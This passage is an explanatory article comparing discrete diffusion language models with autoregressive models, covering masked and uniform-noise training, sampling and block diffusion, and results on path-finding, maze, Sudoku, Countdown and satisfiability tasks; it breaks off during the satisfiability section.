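# Discrete diffusion language models compared with autoregressive models on reasoning and constrained tasks

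## What is a discrete diffusion language model, and how does it generate text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which also lets it generate text. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. Nearly all well-known language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model is instead trained to restore texts in which some tokens have been blanked out or swapped for random ones. To write something new, it starts with an answer made entirely of blanks or random tokens and replaces them over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. "Discrete" means that this blanking or swapping applies to the tokens themselves. Continuous diffusion models first turn the tokens into vectors and add numerical noise to those,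 much as image generators do with pixels.

### The autoregressive starting point

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence of $L$ tokens into $L$ factors:

$$p(x) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The equation is exact for any order of the tokens, and left to right is a choice that happens to suit language. An autoregressive model uses one network for all the factors. In training, the whole text is already available, so a single pass of the network yields all $L$ predictions, and the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities it gave to the true tokens. Generating a text of $L$ tokens takes $L$ passes, because the model must produce each token before it can predict the next. *Discrete Diffusion Models*, a survey by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), notes a further limitation, which is that an autoregressive model conditions everything after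 a token on that token and never revises it.

Both kinds of model normally use a transformer, a network whose central operation, attention, lets the computation at one position draw on the contents of other positions. Autoregressive models use causal attention, in which a position draws only on itself and the positions to its left. Later tokens therefore cannot change the intermediate results for earlier ones, so the software stores those results in a key-value (KV) cache and reuses them at every later step. The basic diffusion models use bidirectional attention, in which every position draws on the whole sequence. The network needs this to fill a gap using the text on both sides, but each new token then changes the computation at every other position, so stored results become out of date. For this reason, LLaDA, the model described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues,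 2025), cannot use a KV cache.

### Masking and the loss

The commonest corruption at large scale, according to *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is masking. The recipe in LLaDA is short. Take a training text $x_0$, draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replace each token, independently of the others, with a mask symbol with probability $t$. At $t = 0$ the text is intact and at $t = 1$ nothing of it remains. The network reads the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Each damaged copy then incurs a penalty of

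$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions, $x_0^i$ is the true token at position $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Visible tokens contribute nothing. The loss is the average of this penalty over training texts, values of $t$ and random placings of the masks.

Take the sentence "Anna moved to Rome in May" and count each word as one token. Suppose the draw gives $t = 0.5$ and the masks happen to fall on three words:

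Anna □ to □ in □

Suppose also that the network gives the true words "moved", "Rome" and "May" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 0.51, 2.30 and 1.61, which add up to 4.42. Dividing by $t$ gives a loss of about 8.85 for this damaged copy, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next time the sentence comes up, it will have a different $t$ and different gaps.

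Dividing by $t$ makes every noise level count equally. Masking hides $tL$ tokens on average, so without the division, a lightly masked text would add fewer terms to the sum and count for less. As Nie and colleagues explain, the weighted loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which an autoregressive model minimises directly. Older masked language models such as Google's BERT (2018) hid a fixed share of the tokens. They learned to fill blanks, but their loss was not a bound of this kind, and they were poor at writing text from scratch.

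In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) rewrite the same loss as a weighted sum over every possible set of masked positions. The six-word sentence has 63 such sets, which give 192 separate prediction problems, against six for an autoregressive model. The gap grows exponentially with length. With these weights, the loss equals the loss from predicting the sentence one token at a time, averaged over all 720 orders in which its six words could be filled in. A masked diffusion model therefore trains for every order at once. This gives it freedom in the order of generation but makes training harder, because many of the prediction problems are difficult, such as guessing the first word from "□ □ □ □ in □". Kim and colleagues prove that for some simple kinds of data a large share of these problems are computationally intractable, even though predicting the tokens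 in a suitable order would be easy.

### The generation loop

To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a fully masked answer of a preset length. Kim and colleagues break each step into two operations: choose some masked positions, then choose a token for each of them from the network's probabilities. The loop repeats until no masks remain. Each round is one unmasking step and costs one pass of the network. If the prompt asks for a translation of the Italian "Anna si è trasferita a Roma a maggio", a run in three steps might go like this:

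| Unmasking steps done | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Anna □ □ Rome □ □ |
| 2 | Anna □ to Rome □ May |
| 3 | Anna moved to Rome in May |

In the notation of the loss, $t$ falls from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 to 0. At each step from $t$ to a lower level $s$, the network predicts every masked token, and the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) keeps a fraction $(t-s)/t$ of the predictions and discards the rest. Here it keeps two of six, then two of four, then both of the last two. Nie and colleagues call the discarding "remasking", although the discarded tokens never entered the answer. Elsewhere the word usually means returning an already written token to the masked state.

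The number of steps is a setting. The model could write this answer one token at a time in six steps, or all at once in one. Using fewer steps is faster, but the sampler draws the tokens within each step independently, so they may not fit together. The length is also a setting. During fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, Nie and colleagues padded short answers with an end-of-text token. LLaDA learned to fill surplus positions with this token, which the software then removes.

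In theory, the sampler chooses positions at random, filling each masked position with probability $(t-s)/t$. In practice, most samplers use some form of confidence decoding, which fills the masked positions where the most likely token has the highest probability. In the translation, the names are nearly certain, say 0.97 for "Anna" and 0.95 for "Rome", while the probability at the verb's position is split between "moved" and "relocated", so the verb is filled in later. A common variant fills every position whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so it fills more positions per step where the text is easy to predict. Other rules rank positions by entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, or by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens (margin decoding).

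A sampler can also fill the leftmost mask at every step, which makes the same network generate text from left to right, as Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Flexibility Trap*. This is useful for research because experimenters can test the effect of generation order without changing the weights. Comparing a diffusion model with a separately trained autoregressive model mixes that effect with the effects of every other difference between the two models.

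Generation in "any order" is often restricted in practice, because many samplers divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. Ni and colleagues, following earlier work, use blocks of 32 tokens in an answer of up to 256. The model can fill in the tokens within a block in any order, but it can't write the conclusion first, and with a block size of one it has no choice of order at all.

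The basic masked model never changes a token once it has written it, whatever rule picks the positions. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) build this into the network's output, which copies every visible token forward. If "Rome" had been a mistake in step 1, the model would have had to work around it in steps 2 and 3.

### Uniform noise

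Uniform-noise diffusion replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For example, "Anna moved to Rome in May" might become "Anna violin to Rome seven May". The random tokens aren't marked, so the network has to find the errors as well as fix them. The advantage is that it can change any token at every step.

The clearest current example is DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in 2026. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the full procedure. Training replaces each token in a 256-token block with a random one with probability $t$, and the loss is the cross-entropy over all 256 positions, with no $1/t$ weight. Generation starts from 256 random tokens. After each pass, the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, accepts those with the lowest entropy until their total reaches a small limit, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.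 The next pass predicts every position again, including the accepted ones. The sampler stops when the average entropy is very low and the most likely text has stayed the same for two passes in a row, or after 48 passes. It takes about 12 passes on average.

Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents this as the solution to a limitation of masking, where a word is "locked in" as soon as it appears. Google is explaining its own product, but its description of masked models agrees with the one in Sahoo and colleagues. Hybrid models mix the two kinds of noise during training. According to a 2025 survey, *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, they include random-token noise for the same reason, so that the model can revisit tokens that pure masking would freeze.

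### Block diffusion

Early diffusion language models had practical troubles that autoregressive ones lack. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) list three in *Block Diffusion*: most wrote answers of a fixed length only, none could reuse stored computation, and their perplexity was worse. (Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text; lower is better.) Their remedy keeps the left-to-right order between blocks and uses diffusion inside each one:

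$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^{b} \mid x^{1}, \dots, x^{b-1})$$

Here $x^b$ is the $b$-th block of tokens. With blocks of three, the model would restore "Anna moved to" in any order, then start on "Rome in May" with the finished first block as context. Attention is bidirectional within a block and causal between blocks. A finished block never changes, so its cached keys and values stay exact. The answer can be any length, because the model keeps adding blocks until it generates an end marker.

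Block diffusion models are trained with blocks built into their attention, whereas LLaDA's sampler imposes blocks only during generation. LLaDA was trained on whole sequences with bidirectional attention throughout, so dividing its answer into blocks restricts the order in which it generates tokens but doesn't make the key-value cache exact. DiffusionGemma is a block diffusion model with blocks of 256 tokens, and it can revise a token only until that token's block is finished.

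Block size can range from one token, where the formula is the same as the autoregressive one, to the whole sequence. Arriola and colleagues trained a block diffusion model with one-token blocks and an ordinary autoregressive model on the same 16 billion tokens. The two have the same loss in expectation, but the diffusion model had a perplexity of up to 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. The difference arose because random masking hides only half the tokens on average, so each training batch gave the diffusion model half as many predictions to learn from and made its updates noisier. When they masked every token, its perplexity also fell to 22.88. At least some of the early gap between the two families therefore came from noisy training, not from the order in which the models generate text.

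The model can start each block only after finishing the one before it. *Set Diffusion* (2026) argues that this limits both parallel generation and edits at arbitrary places in a text.

### Two ways of scoring

Experiments on puzzles and mathematics mostly report exact match, the share of problems whose whole answer is correct. In Sudoku, a grid with one wrong cell scores zero. Long answers are therefore much harder to get right: a model that fills each of 50 empty cells correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, solves only about 60% of grids. In mathematics, the "whole answer" is usually just the final result. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (Mann, Fhima and colleagues, 2026) scores several mathematics benchmarks this way, without marking the working.

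The other measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Researchers sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which they then average over problems. With ten answers of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92.

The choice of $k$ can reverse the ranking of two samplers. For example, two samplers might each attempt two problems ten times. If one solves the first problem every time but never solves the second, it scores 0.50 at every $k$. If the other solves each problem three times, it scores 0.30 at pass@1 but 0.92 at pass@5. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@$k$ at large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all. Ni and colleagues use the large-$k$ score as a proxy for what a model could achieve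 after reinforcement learning, since such training can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces.

### A short history

The first attempts to apply diffusion to language date from 2021. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Sander Dieleman (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, names three: D3PM, SUNDAE and multinomial diffusion, which used uniform noise. D3PM was the general framework, describing corruption with a matrix of probabilities for turning one token into another. Masking and uniform noise were special cases, and masking gave the best results. Interest moved to continuous methods in 2022, then back to discrete ones after 2023. Dieleman offers some tentative reasons, including a 2023 estimate that a continuous model needed 64 times the training compute of an autoregressive one.

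In 2024, Sahoo and colleagues, and in parallel a method called MD4, simplified masked diffusion by reducing D3PM's complicated objective to a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses. With a modern network and careful engineering, Sahoo and colleagues came within 15 to 25% of autoregressive perplexity. In 2025, two models scaled this approach to the size of a usable chatbot. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Dream-7B started from the weights of an existing autoregressive model. Both use the $1/t$ loss, as *Learning When to Commit* (2026) notes. These models are now old, but much of the research on decoding order still uses them. Comparisons from that period also need some care. Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the data differed in kind as well as amount.

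As of late 2026, diffusion language models differ in their noise and in their layout. Masking is still the most common type of noise, and Mann and colleagues report that most recent large models use block diffusion. Some models, such as SDAR and LLaDA 2.0, use both. LLaDA 2.1, which has versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters, is a block model with hybrid noise. DiffusionGemma, with about 25 billion parameters, combines uniform noise with blocks, and *One Block Ahead* (2026) describes it as the only known model that does. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that starting from autoregressive weights has become common, and DiffusionGemma can still write left to right with a modest loss of quality. Some companies sell access to diffusion models without releasing the weights. For example, The Decoder reports that the startup Inception released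 Mercury 2 in early 2026 and calls it the first diffusion-based reasoning model. Researchers are also returning to continuous diffusion.

### What advocates claim

Speed is the main selling point of the commercial models. The case for better reasoning rests on four other claims.

The most common argument for diffusion models is about planning. An autoregressive model has to write the first move of a route before the later ones, and it cannot change a bad one later. A diffusion model can fill in the destination or a forced middle step first and work outwards from there. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) was an early paper to make this argument for masked diffusion. A closely related argument is about order. Someone solving a Sudoku fills in the forced cells first, wherever they are, and a model that can write in any order could do the same. Whether it does depends on the rule that picks the positions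 and on how well the network handles the hard prediction problems that any-order training creates.

The claim that diffusion models can correct themselves needs the most qualification. A plain masked model cannot change a token once it is written, so Yuan and colleagues' description of diffusion as allowing "global revision at every stage of generation" is wrong for such models. The description can hold for models with uniform or hybrid noise, and for masked models with an added way to remask tokens, but even these models may not identify which tokens are wrong.

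Infilling, which means writing a missing passage from the text on both sides, looks like the safest of the four because a masked model does almost exactly this in training. The layout matters more than the noise here, because a model with bidirectional attention over the whole sequence can use the text after the gap, while a block diffusion model generating in its usual order conditions only on the current block and the text before it.

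## How do the two kinds of model compare at finding paths in graphs and mazes?

The simplest test of the planning claim is a task where an early choice depends on something much later in the answer, such as finding a path through a graph. Researchers can generate millions of these puzzles, control their difficulty and check every answer automatically. In most of these experiments, they train small models from scratch on the puzzles alone. This keeps other training data from affecting the comparison, but the results are weak evidence about large models trained on ordinary text.

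### The star graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the test that much of the later work uses. The test uses a star graph, in which $d$ separate arms of equal length $l$ run outwards from a centre and one arm ends at the goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the centre and the goal. The model has to write the path between them. Every graph uses new random numbers as node names, so memorising old graphs doesn't help.

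Here is a small star with three arms of three steps each:

9→1, 7→4, 12→5, 7→9, 3→12, 1→14, 8→2, 7→3, 4→8 (start 7, goal 14)

The answer is 7, 9, 1, 14. After writing 7, an autoregressive model has to choose between 4, 9 and 3, and the edges at node 7 don't show which one leads to 14. To do better than a one-in-three guess, or one in $d$ for a graph with $d$ arms, the network has to trace the arms internally before it writes the next token. Working backward from 14 requires no guessing, because each node after 7 has only one edge leading into it: 14 from 1, 1 from 9, and 9 from 7.

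A transformer could in principle trace the path backward internally and then write it forwards, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it doesn't learn to do this through ordinary training. During training, an autoregressive model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). When the model has to predict 1, its input already includes 7 and 9, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 9. It can find 14 the same way. They call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

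The shortcut works for every token except the first step. The model must then learn the whole trace from that token alone, and the feedback is all or nothing because one wrong link usually gives a wrong answer. If each of the $l$ links could be any of $|C|$ candidate operations, there are $|C|^l$ combinations to search. Training here never produces a good next-token predictor, which is a different problem from the familiar one of small errors accumulating over a long answer.

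Their experiments fit this account. They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention. With 200,000 examples, the models fitted the training data but scored about $1/d$ on new graphs of the same shape. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, wherever it led. Training on the reversed path greatly improved the scores, even for models trained from scratch, so the networks were capable of the computation.

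### Planning distance

Reversing the answer doesn't solve the problem when both directions are hard. *Beyond Autoregression* used a task in which two paths cross, so there is a fork both ways. In one example, the correct path is 8→2→0→11→5→3 and the distracting one is 6→2→10→4→1→9. At node 2, the model has to choose between 0 and 10 going forwards, and between 8 and 6 going backwards. The planning distance, which is how far beyond the crossing a model must look to tell the right branch from the wrong one, ranged from 0 to 5.

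All the models were three-layer transformers with about 6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples of mixed distances. The autoregressive model scored 100% at distances 0 and 1, where it can more or less copy the next node from the prompt. At distances 2 to 5 it scored 51.1%, 46.9%, 52.0% and 49.9%, about what guessing between two branches would give. An autoregressive model trained on reversed paths solved only distances 4 and 5. The diffusion model scored 100% at every distance.

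More data helped the autoregressive model, but the amount it needed grew exponentially with the distance. Larger autoregressive models with 85 million, 303 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 50,000 examples, still failed at some distances. A fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters solved them all, which shows that an autoregressive model can do this task. Its size may not be the whole reason, since it was also pretrained on a huge amount of text. The diffusion model made 1,200 passes through the data and the autoregressive model made 200, but this difference probably matters less than it seems to, because the autoregressive model was trained until it stopped improving.

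The paper's explanation is "subgoal imbalance", which means that some tokens are far harder than others to learn to predict from only the text to their left. A diffusion model learns to predict the same hard token in many different contexts. In the star above, the hard token is 9, and an autoregressive model always has to predict it from the prompt and the 7. Masked training also produces examples such as "7 □ 1 14", where □ is a masked token and finding the 9 takes one lookup, and "7 □ □ 14", where it takes two. Under LLaDA's masking recipe, when the first step is masked, the node after it is visible a third of the time on average.

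Training on easier versions of a prediction seems to help the diffusion model with the hard version. When the mask covered a hard token at planning distance 3 and everything after it, the diffusion model had to make exactly the same prediction as the autoregressive model, and its loss on that token was much lower. Some of the benefit therefore came from training, before any choice of decoding order.

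### Filling in the path from the goal

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, studied how diffusion models use their ability to generate tokens in any order. They trained both kinds of model, with the same transformer backbone, on up to 50 million unrepeated star graphs and measured how many examples each needed to keep its exact-match accuracy above 95%. As the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose steeply for the autoregressive model and much more slowly for the diffusion model. Models of other sizes showed the same gap.

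When the diffusion model wrote one token per step, it consistently filled in the path from the goal back to the start. It made the forced lookups from the worked example one at a time, using each new node as the anchor for the next.

To test whether this explains the gap, Trainin and colleagues changed the task so that both models needed the same kind of step. The models needed similar numbers of examples when both had to write the path backwards, and also when the prompt included the first step. The diffusion model also lost its advantage when the answer was only the first step, because it then had no later positions to fill in first.

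During training, the diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump, while the autoregressive model's rose in two, separated by a long plateau. The autoregressive model's first jump came at the same point in training as the diffusion model's jump. Trainin and colleagues think that both models learn single lookups at this point, and that the autoregressive model still has to learn to chain them.

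On this evidence, the diffusion model hasn't learned to look ahead but fills in the path in an order that doesn't require it. Trainin and colleagues also tried a graph with forks next to both the start and the goal, and gave the model a node in the middle of the path. It worked outwards from that node in both directions. The crossing paths in *Beyond Autoregression* can also be solved without looking ahead. The only edge from 8 leads to 2, and the edges into 3, 5, 11 and 0 also lead back to 2, so a model that works inwards from both ends never has to choose a branch. Trainin and colleagues leave open whether diffusion would have any advantage on a problem with no forced place to start.

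The star graph had become a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction can learn any task, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024). Trainin and colleagues' results weaken this case against autoregressive models, because their autoregressive models learned most of their star graphs almost perfectly. The models needed up to 50 million examples, and they failed to converge unless the loss covered the graph description as well as the path. So the advantage of diffusion models on star graphs is largely that they train more efficiently.

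Block diffusion loses part of this advantage. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-token path into two blocks of five, their diffusion model filled the first block from left to right, because the tokens on the goal side didn't exist yet. In the second block, it worked from the goal again.

### Failed runs and a reversal

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, repeated the star-graph comparison with five arms of length five and 800,000 training examples. They matched the models in parameter count and trained each one eight times with different random seeds. The autoregressive models stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing among five arms. Standard masked diffusion and block diffusion came close to 100%.

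However, only some of the masked model's eight runs solved the task. The others stagnated, so the near-perfect figure presumably describes the successful runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random masking, which trains the model to predict tokens in every order when only the goal-to-start order gives a strong signal. A run that doesn't find this order early can get stuck guessing forwards. Masking the early tokens more often, to keep the goal side visible, sped up the start of training, but uniform masking caught up by 200,000 steps and ended with higher accuracy.

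Jigsaw, one of their own designs, directly tests the effect of generation order. It picks the next block by the model's confidence, then writes the tokens inside that block from left to right. On the star graph, it failed with blocks of four tokens, partly succeeded with blocks of two, and was nearly perfect with blocks of one, which have no left-to-right constraint.

Wang and colleagues then tested the same families of models on in-context linear regression, where the ranking reversed. Each prompt contains 20 pairs of an input vector $x$ and a number $y = w^\top x$, with hidden weights $w$ that change from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer $w$ and predict $y$ for 20 new inputs. All the models did reasonably well with 10 dimensions. With 20 dimensions, the pairs are only just enough to determine $w$. The autoregressive model still reached a mean squared error near zero, but standard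 masked diffusion often got stuck between 10 and 15, compared with 20 for predicting zero every time.

On the regression task, Jigsaw with blocks of four did about as well as the autoregressive model, so the design that caused failure at path-finding fixed the problem here. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention across the whole sequence lets the training signals from different pairs interfere, whereas a small left-to-right block keeps each input tied to its own output, but they didn't isolate that cause. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any general claim that diffusion models reason better. In this task, no later token makes an earlier one easy to predict, and being able to write in any order only made training harder.

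### Arms of unequal length

Even on star graphs, the advantage depends on a detail of the design. Equal arms mean that every answer has the same length, so a masked model knows exactly which position each node belongs in. Patel, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Insertion Language Models*, removed this regularity. Their easy set has three equal arms. In the medium and hard sets, the arms differ in length and the start lies away from the junction. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) reports these exact-match scores:

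| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 32.3% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 100% | 36.5% | 21.0% |
| Insertion model | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

On the medium set, masked diffusion did less than half as well as the autoregressive model, and on the hard set both did poorly. Masked diffusion probably had trouble because it can identify the node before the goal, but the correct position for that node depends on the length of the path, which hasn't been determined yet. An insertion model can also generate tokens in any order, but it adds them between existing ones, so the sequence grows as needed. It solved nearly all the problems, which suggests that masked diffusion's difficulty came from its fixed positions rather than from the order of generation.

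### Mazes

Mazes are a harder test than star graphs because they have many junctions. Their passages also run both ways, and there are forks even when working back from the goal, which is the easy direction in a star graph. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) compared next-token training with what is essentially masked diffusion training. Each model was trained on 100,000 mazes and scored on how often its path exactly matched a reference path.

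The study used two kinds of maze. The first kind has exactly one route between any two cells, and that route tends to be long. In the second, walls fill 30 to 50% of the cells at random, and there may be several shortest routes. For the second kind, Nolte and colleagues took the autoregressive models' scores from earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, who also trained some of their models on search traces, which are records of a standard search algorithm (A*) solving the maze.

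| Maze and model | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route: autoregressive, 8M parameters | 45.2% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| One route: masked training, 8M | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Random walls: autoregressive, 175M | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Random walls: autoregressive with search traces, 175M | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Random walls: masked training, 8M | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

On 5×5 mazes with one route, both models scored 100%. On 10×10 mazes, the autoregressive model fitted its training mazes faster, but its accuracy on new ones levelled off at around 50%. The masked model solved all the new ones after training on only 25,000 mazes. The scores on mazes with random walls may be slightly too low, because the test accepted only one of the shortest routes and some of the masked model's "errors" were equally short.

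Both models wrote their routes from left to right, always taking the most likely token, so the masked model's lead must come from training or architecture. It can't come from filling in the path backwards, as its lead on Trainin and colleagues' star graphs did. Only the masked model had a separate encoder for reading its input. But when Nolte and colleagues gave the autoregressive model the same encoder-decoder design on 10×10 mazes, it did worse, so they used the stronger version without the separate encoder for the comparison.

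Training is therefore the likelier cause, which fits the explanation in *Beyond Autoregression*. Masked training often shows the model later parts of the route while it predicts an earlier turn, and this seems to help it predict the turn when those parts are hidden. This is compatible with the star-graph result, where the advantage vanished once the answer was a single node. Such an answer has no later nodes to reveal, so training included no easier versions of the problem.

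The scores also depend on how the models are implemented. Nolte and colleagues found that storing the masked model's position information at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision cut its accuracy on 30×30 mazes from 93.8% to 40%. At lower precision, models tended to find roughly the right route but skip or repeat cells.

Later maze studies mostly compare diffusion models with one another. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses 10×10 mazes, graded by their longest corridor, to study the effect of decoding order. *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) includes an autoregressive baseline, but its main result concerns a continuous diffusion model that passes its uncertain predictions from step to step and picks tokens only at the end. This model was the most accurate of the paper's models on mazes when generation took between 2 and 64 passes of the network.

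## How do they compare on Sudoku and other logic puzzles?

An autoregressive model can learn star graphs if its training answers run backwards, because the goal-to-start order works for every graph. Sudoku has no such fixed order. A standard puzzle is a 9×9 grid in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the easy cells lie in different places in every puzzle. Here is a smaller one, with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes:

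$$
\begin{array}{cc|cc}
\square & \square & \square & 4 \\
\square & \square & 1 & 2 \\
\hline
\square & 1 & \square & \square \\
4 & \square & \square & \square
\end{array}
$$

An autoregressive model normally writes the grid row by row, starting in the top left corner. The clues in that row and column rule out only 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. The cell two to the right must be 3, because its box already contains 1, 2 and 4. The cell between them must then be 2, since its row now has a 3 and a 4 and its column has a 1. That leaves 1 for the corner. Always filling the most constrained cell next solves the whole grid without guessing. A model that works row by row has to make all three deductions internally before it writes its first digit. If it guesses 3 for the corner, no digit fits two cells to the right, and it can't go back and change the corner.

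A masked diffusion model can write the forced 3 first if it has learned to recognise forced cells. Researchers have mostly tested this by training small models from scratch on one kind of puzzle. On Sudoku, the models usually write only the finished grid.

### Perfect scores on an easy dataset

*Beyond Autoregression* trained models on 100,000 Sudoku puzzles from a public collection and tested them on another 1,000. A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while a GPT-2-style autoregressive model solved 20.7% and a fine-tuned LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. The diffusion model made 300 passes through the training data and the GPT-2-style model made 40, by which point it had converged. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) later used the same set-up and reached 98% with a masked diffusion model.

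Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap. They trained models of three sizes and gave each model the row, column and box of every cell. The autoregressive models solved no puzzles at any size. Standard masked diffusion models solved nearly all the puzzles, and still solved more than 90% when limited to five passes of the network per puzzle. The paper gives conflicting figures for the model sizes (12 to 60 million parameters in one place, 22 to 134 million in another).

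Block diffusion solved about 85% of the puzzles. It has to finish the upper rows before it writes anything below them, which makes the column rules harder to satisfy. Jigsaw, which picks the next block by confidence and then writes it from left to right, solved nearly all of them. It learned faster and more steadily with blocks of 18 cells (two full rows) than with blocks of three. Jigsaw still writes most cells in row order, so row order alone, the usual explanation, can't account for a score of zero. The freedom to choose where to start may matter more, or the difference may come from how the two kinds of model train.

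### Countdown and the forced last equation

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines the given numbers to reach a target. With 97, 38, 3 and 17 and a target of 14, one solution is 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42, 42 ÷ 3 = 14. Models write out the equations, so an autoregressive model gets to work step by step here, but it still has to choose a useful first equation before it has written the others. *Beyond Autoregression* trained each model on 500,000 problems and reported these scores:

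| Model | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 85M parameters | 95.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| Autoregressive, 303M | 96.4% | 41.3% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, 13B | 96.5% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion, 6M | 98.1% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| Diffusion, 85M | 99.5% | 91.5% | 46.6% |
| Diffusion, 303M | 99.9% | 88.3% | 39.0% |

With three numbers, the models perform almost equally well. With four, the 85M diffusion model solved twice as many problems as the autoregressive model of the same size, and with five it solved nine times as many. Increasing the models from 85 to 303 million parameters didn't help either kind on the harder problems until the researchers also doubled the training data, which raised the four-number scores to 53.3% for the autoregressive model and 95.6% for the diffusion model. Another autoregressive model, trained on written records of a search that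 included its dead ends, scored 54.2% on four numbers. For five numbers, such a record can reach 60,000 tokens.

The result for the smallest diffusion model seems unreliable. Yu, Byun and colleagues (*Breaking Diffusion*, 2026) ran the same method at 6 million parameters on the same data and got 43.7% with four numbers and 5.8% with five, the latter no better than the larger autoregressive models.

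On four-number problems, the autoregressive model miscalculated only 0.2% of first equations and 7.2% of second ones, but 48.9% of third ones. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64 and then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but the third is false because no correct equation can make 87 from 11 and 64. A correct solution is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. *Beyond Autoregression* calls this kind of error "the regretful compromise" and traces it to bad choices in the first equation, where the autoregressive model made far more planning errors than the diffusion model.

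The diffusion model makes the same kind of mistake, but less often. Given 42, 47, 9 and 14 and a target of 81, it wrote 47 − 42 = 5, 14 × 5 = 70 and 9 + 70 = 81, although 9 + 70 is 79. Every training solution ends in the target, so both kinds of model presumably learn to end there whether or not the arithmetic is correct.

The Game of 24 is Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. Here the paper compared its Countdown models with published results for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The diffusion model solved 76.0% of the puzzles, and the autoregressive model trained on the same data solved 18.8%. GPT-4 solved 4.0% to 9.0% with ordinary prompting. It solved 74.0% with "tree of thoughts", in which a program has GPT-4 propose partial solutions, judge them and backtrack.

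The diffusion model used 37 tokens per problem, counting both prompt and answer. The paper reports that tree of thoughts used 186 times as many, although its own breakdown (1,400 prompt tokens and 2,500 generated ones) gives about 105 times. This comparison is uneven because the diffusion model was a specialist trained on half a million similar problems, while tree of thoughts used a general model that had seen five examples in its prompt. The gap between 76.0% and 18.8% is more informative, because the models with those scores differ mainly in how they generate and train.

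### Boolean satisfiability

In a satisfiability problem, the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. For example, the clauses "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$" all hold if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false and $x_3$ is true. A variable can appear in many clauses, so the right value for the first variable may depend on all the others.

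*Beyond Autoregression* generated random problems with three variables per clause. For $n$ variables it set the number of clauses close to

$$m = 4.258\,n + 58.26\,n^{-2/3}$$

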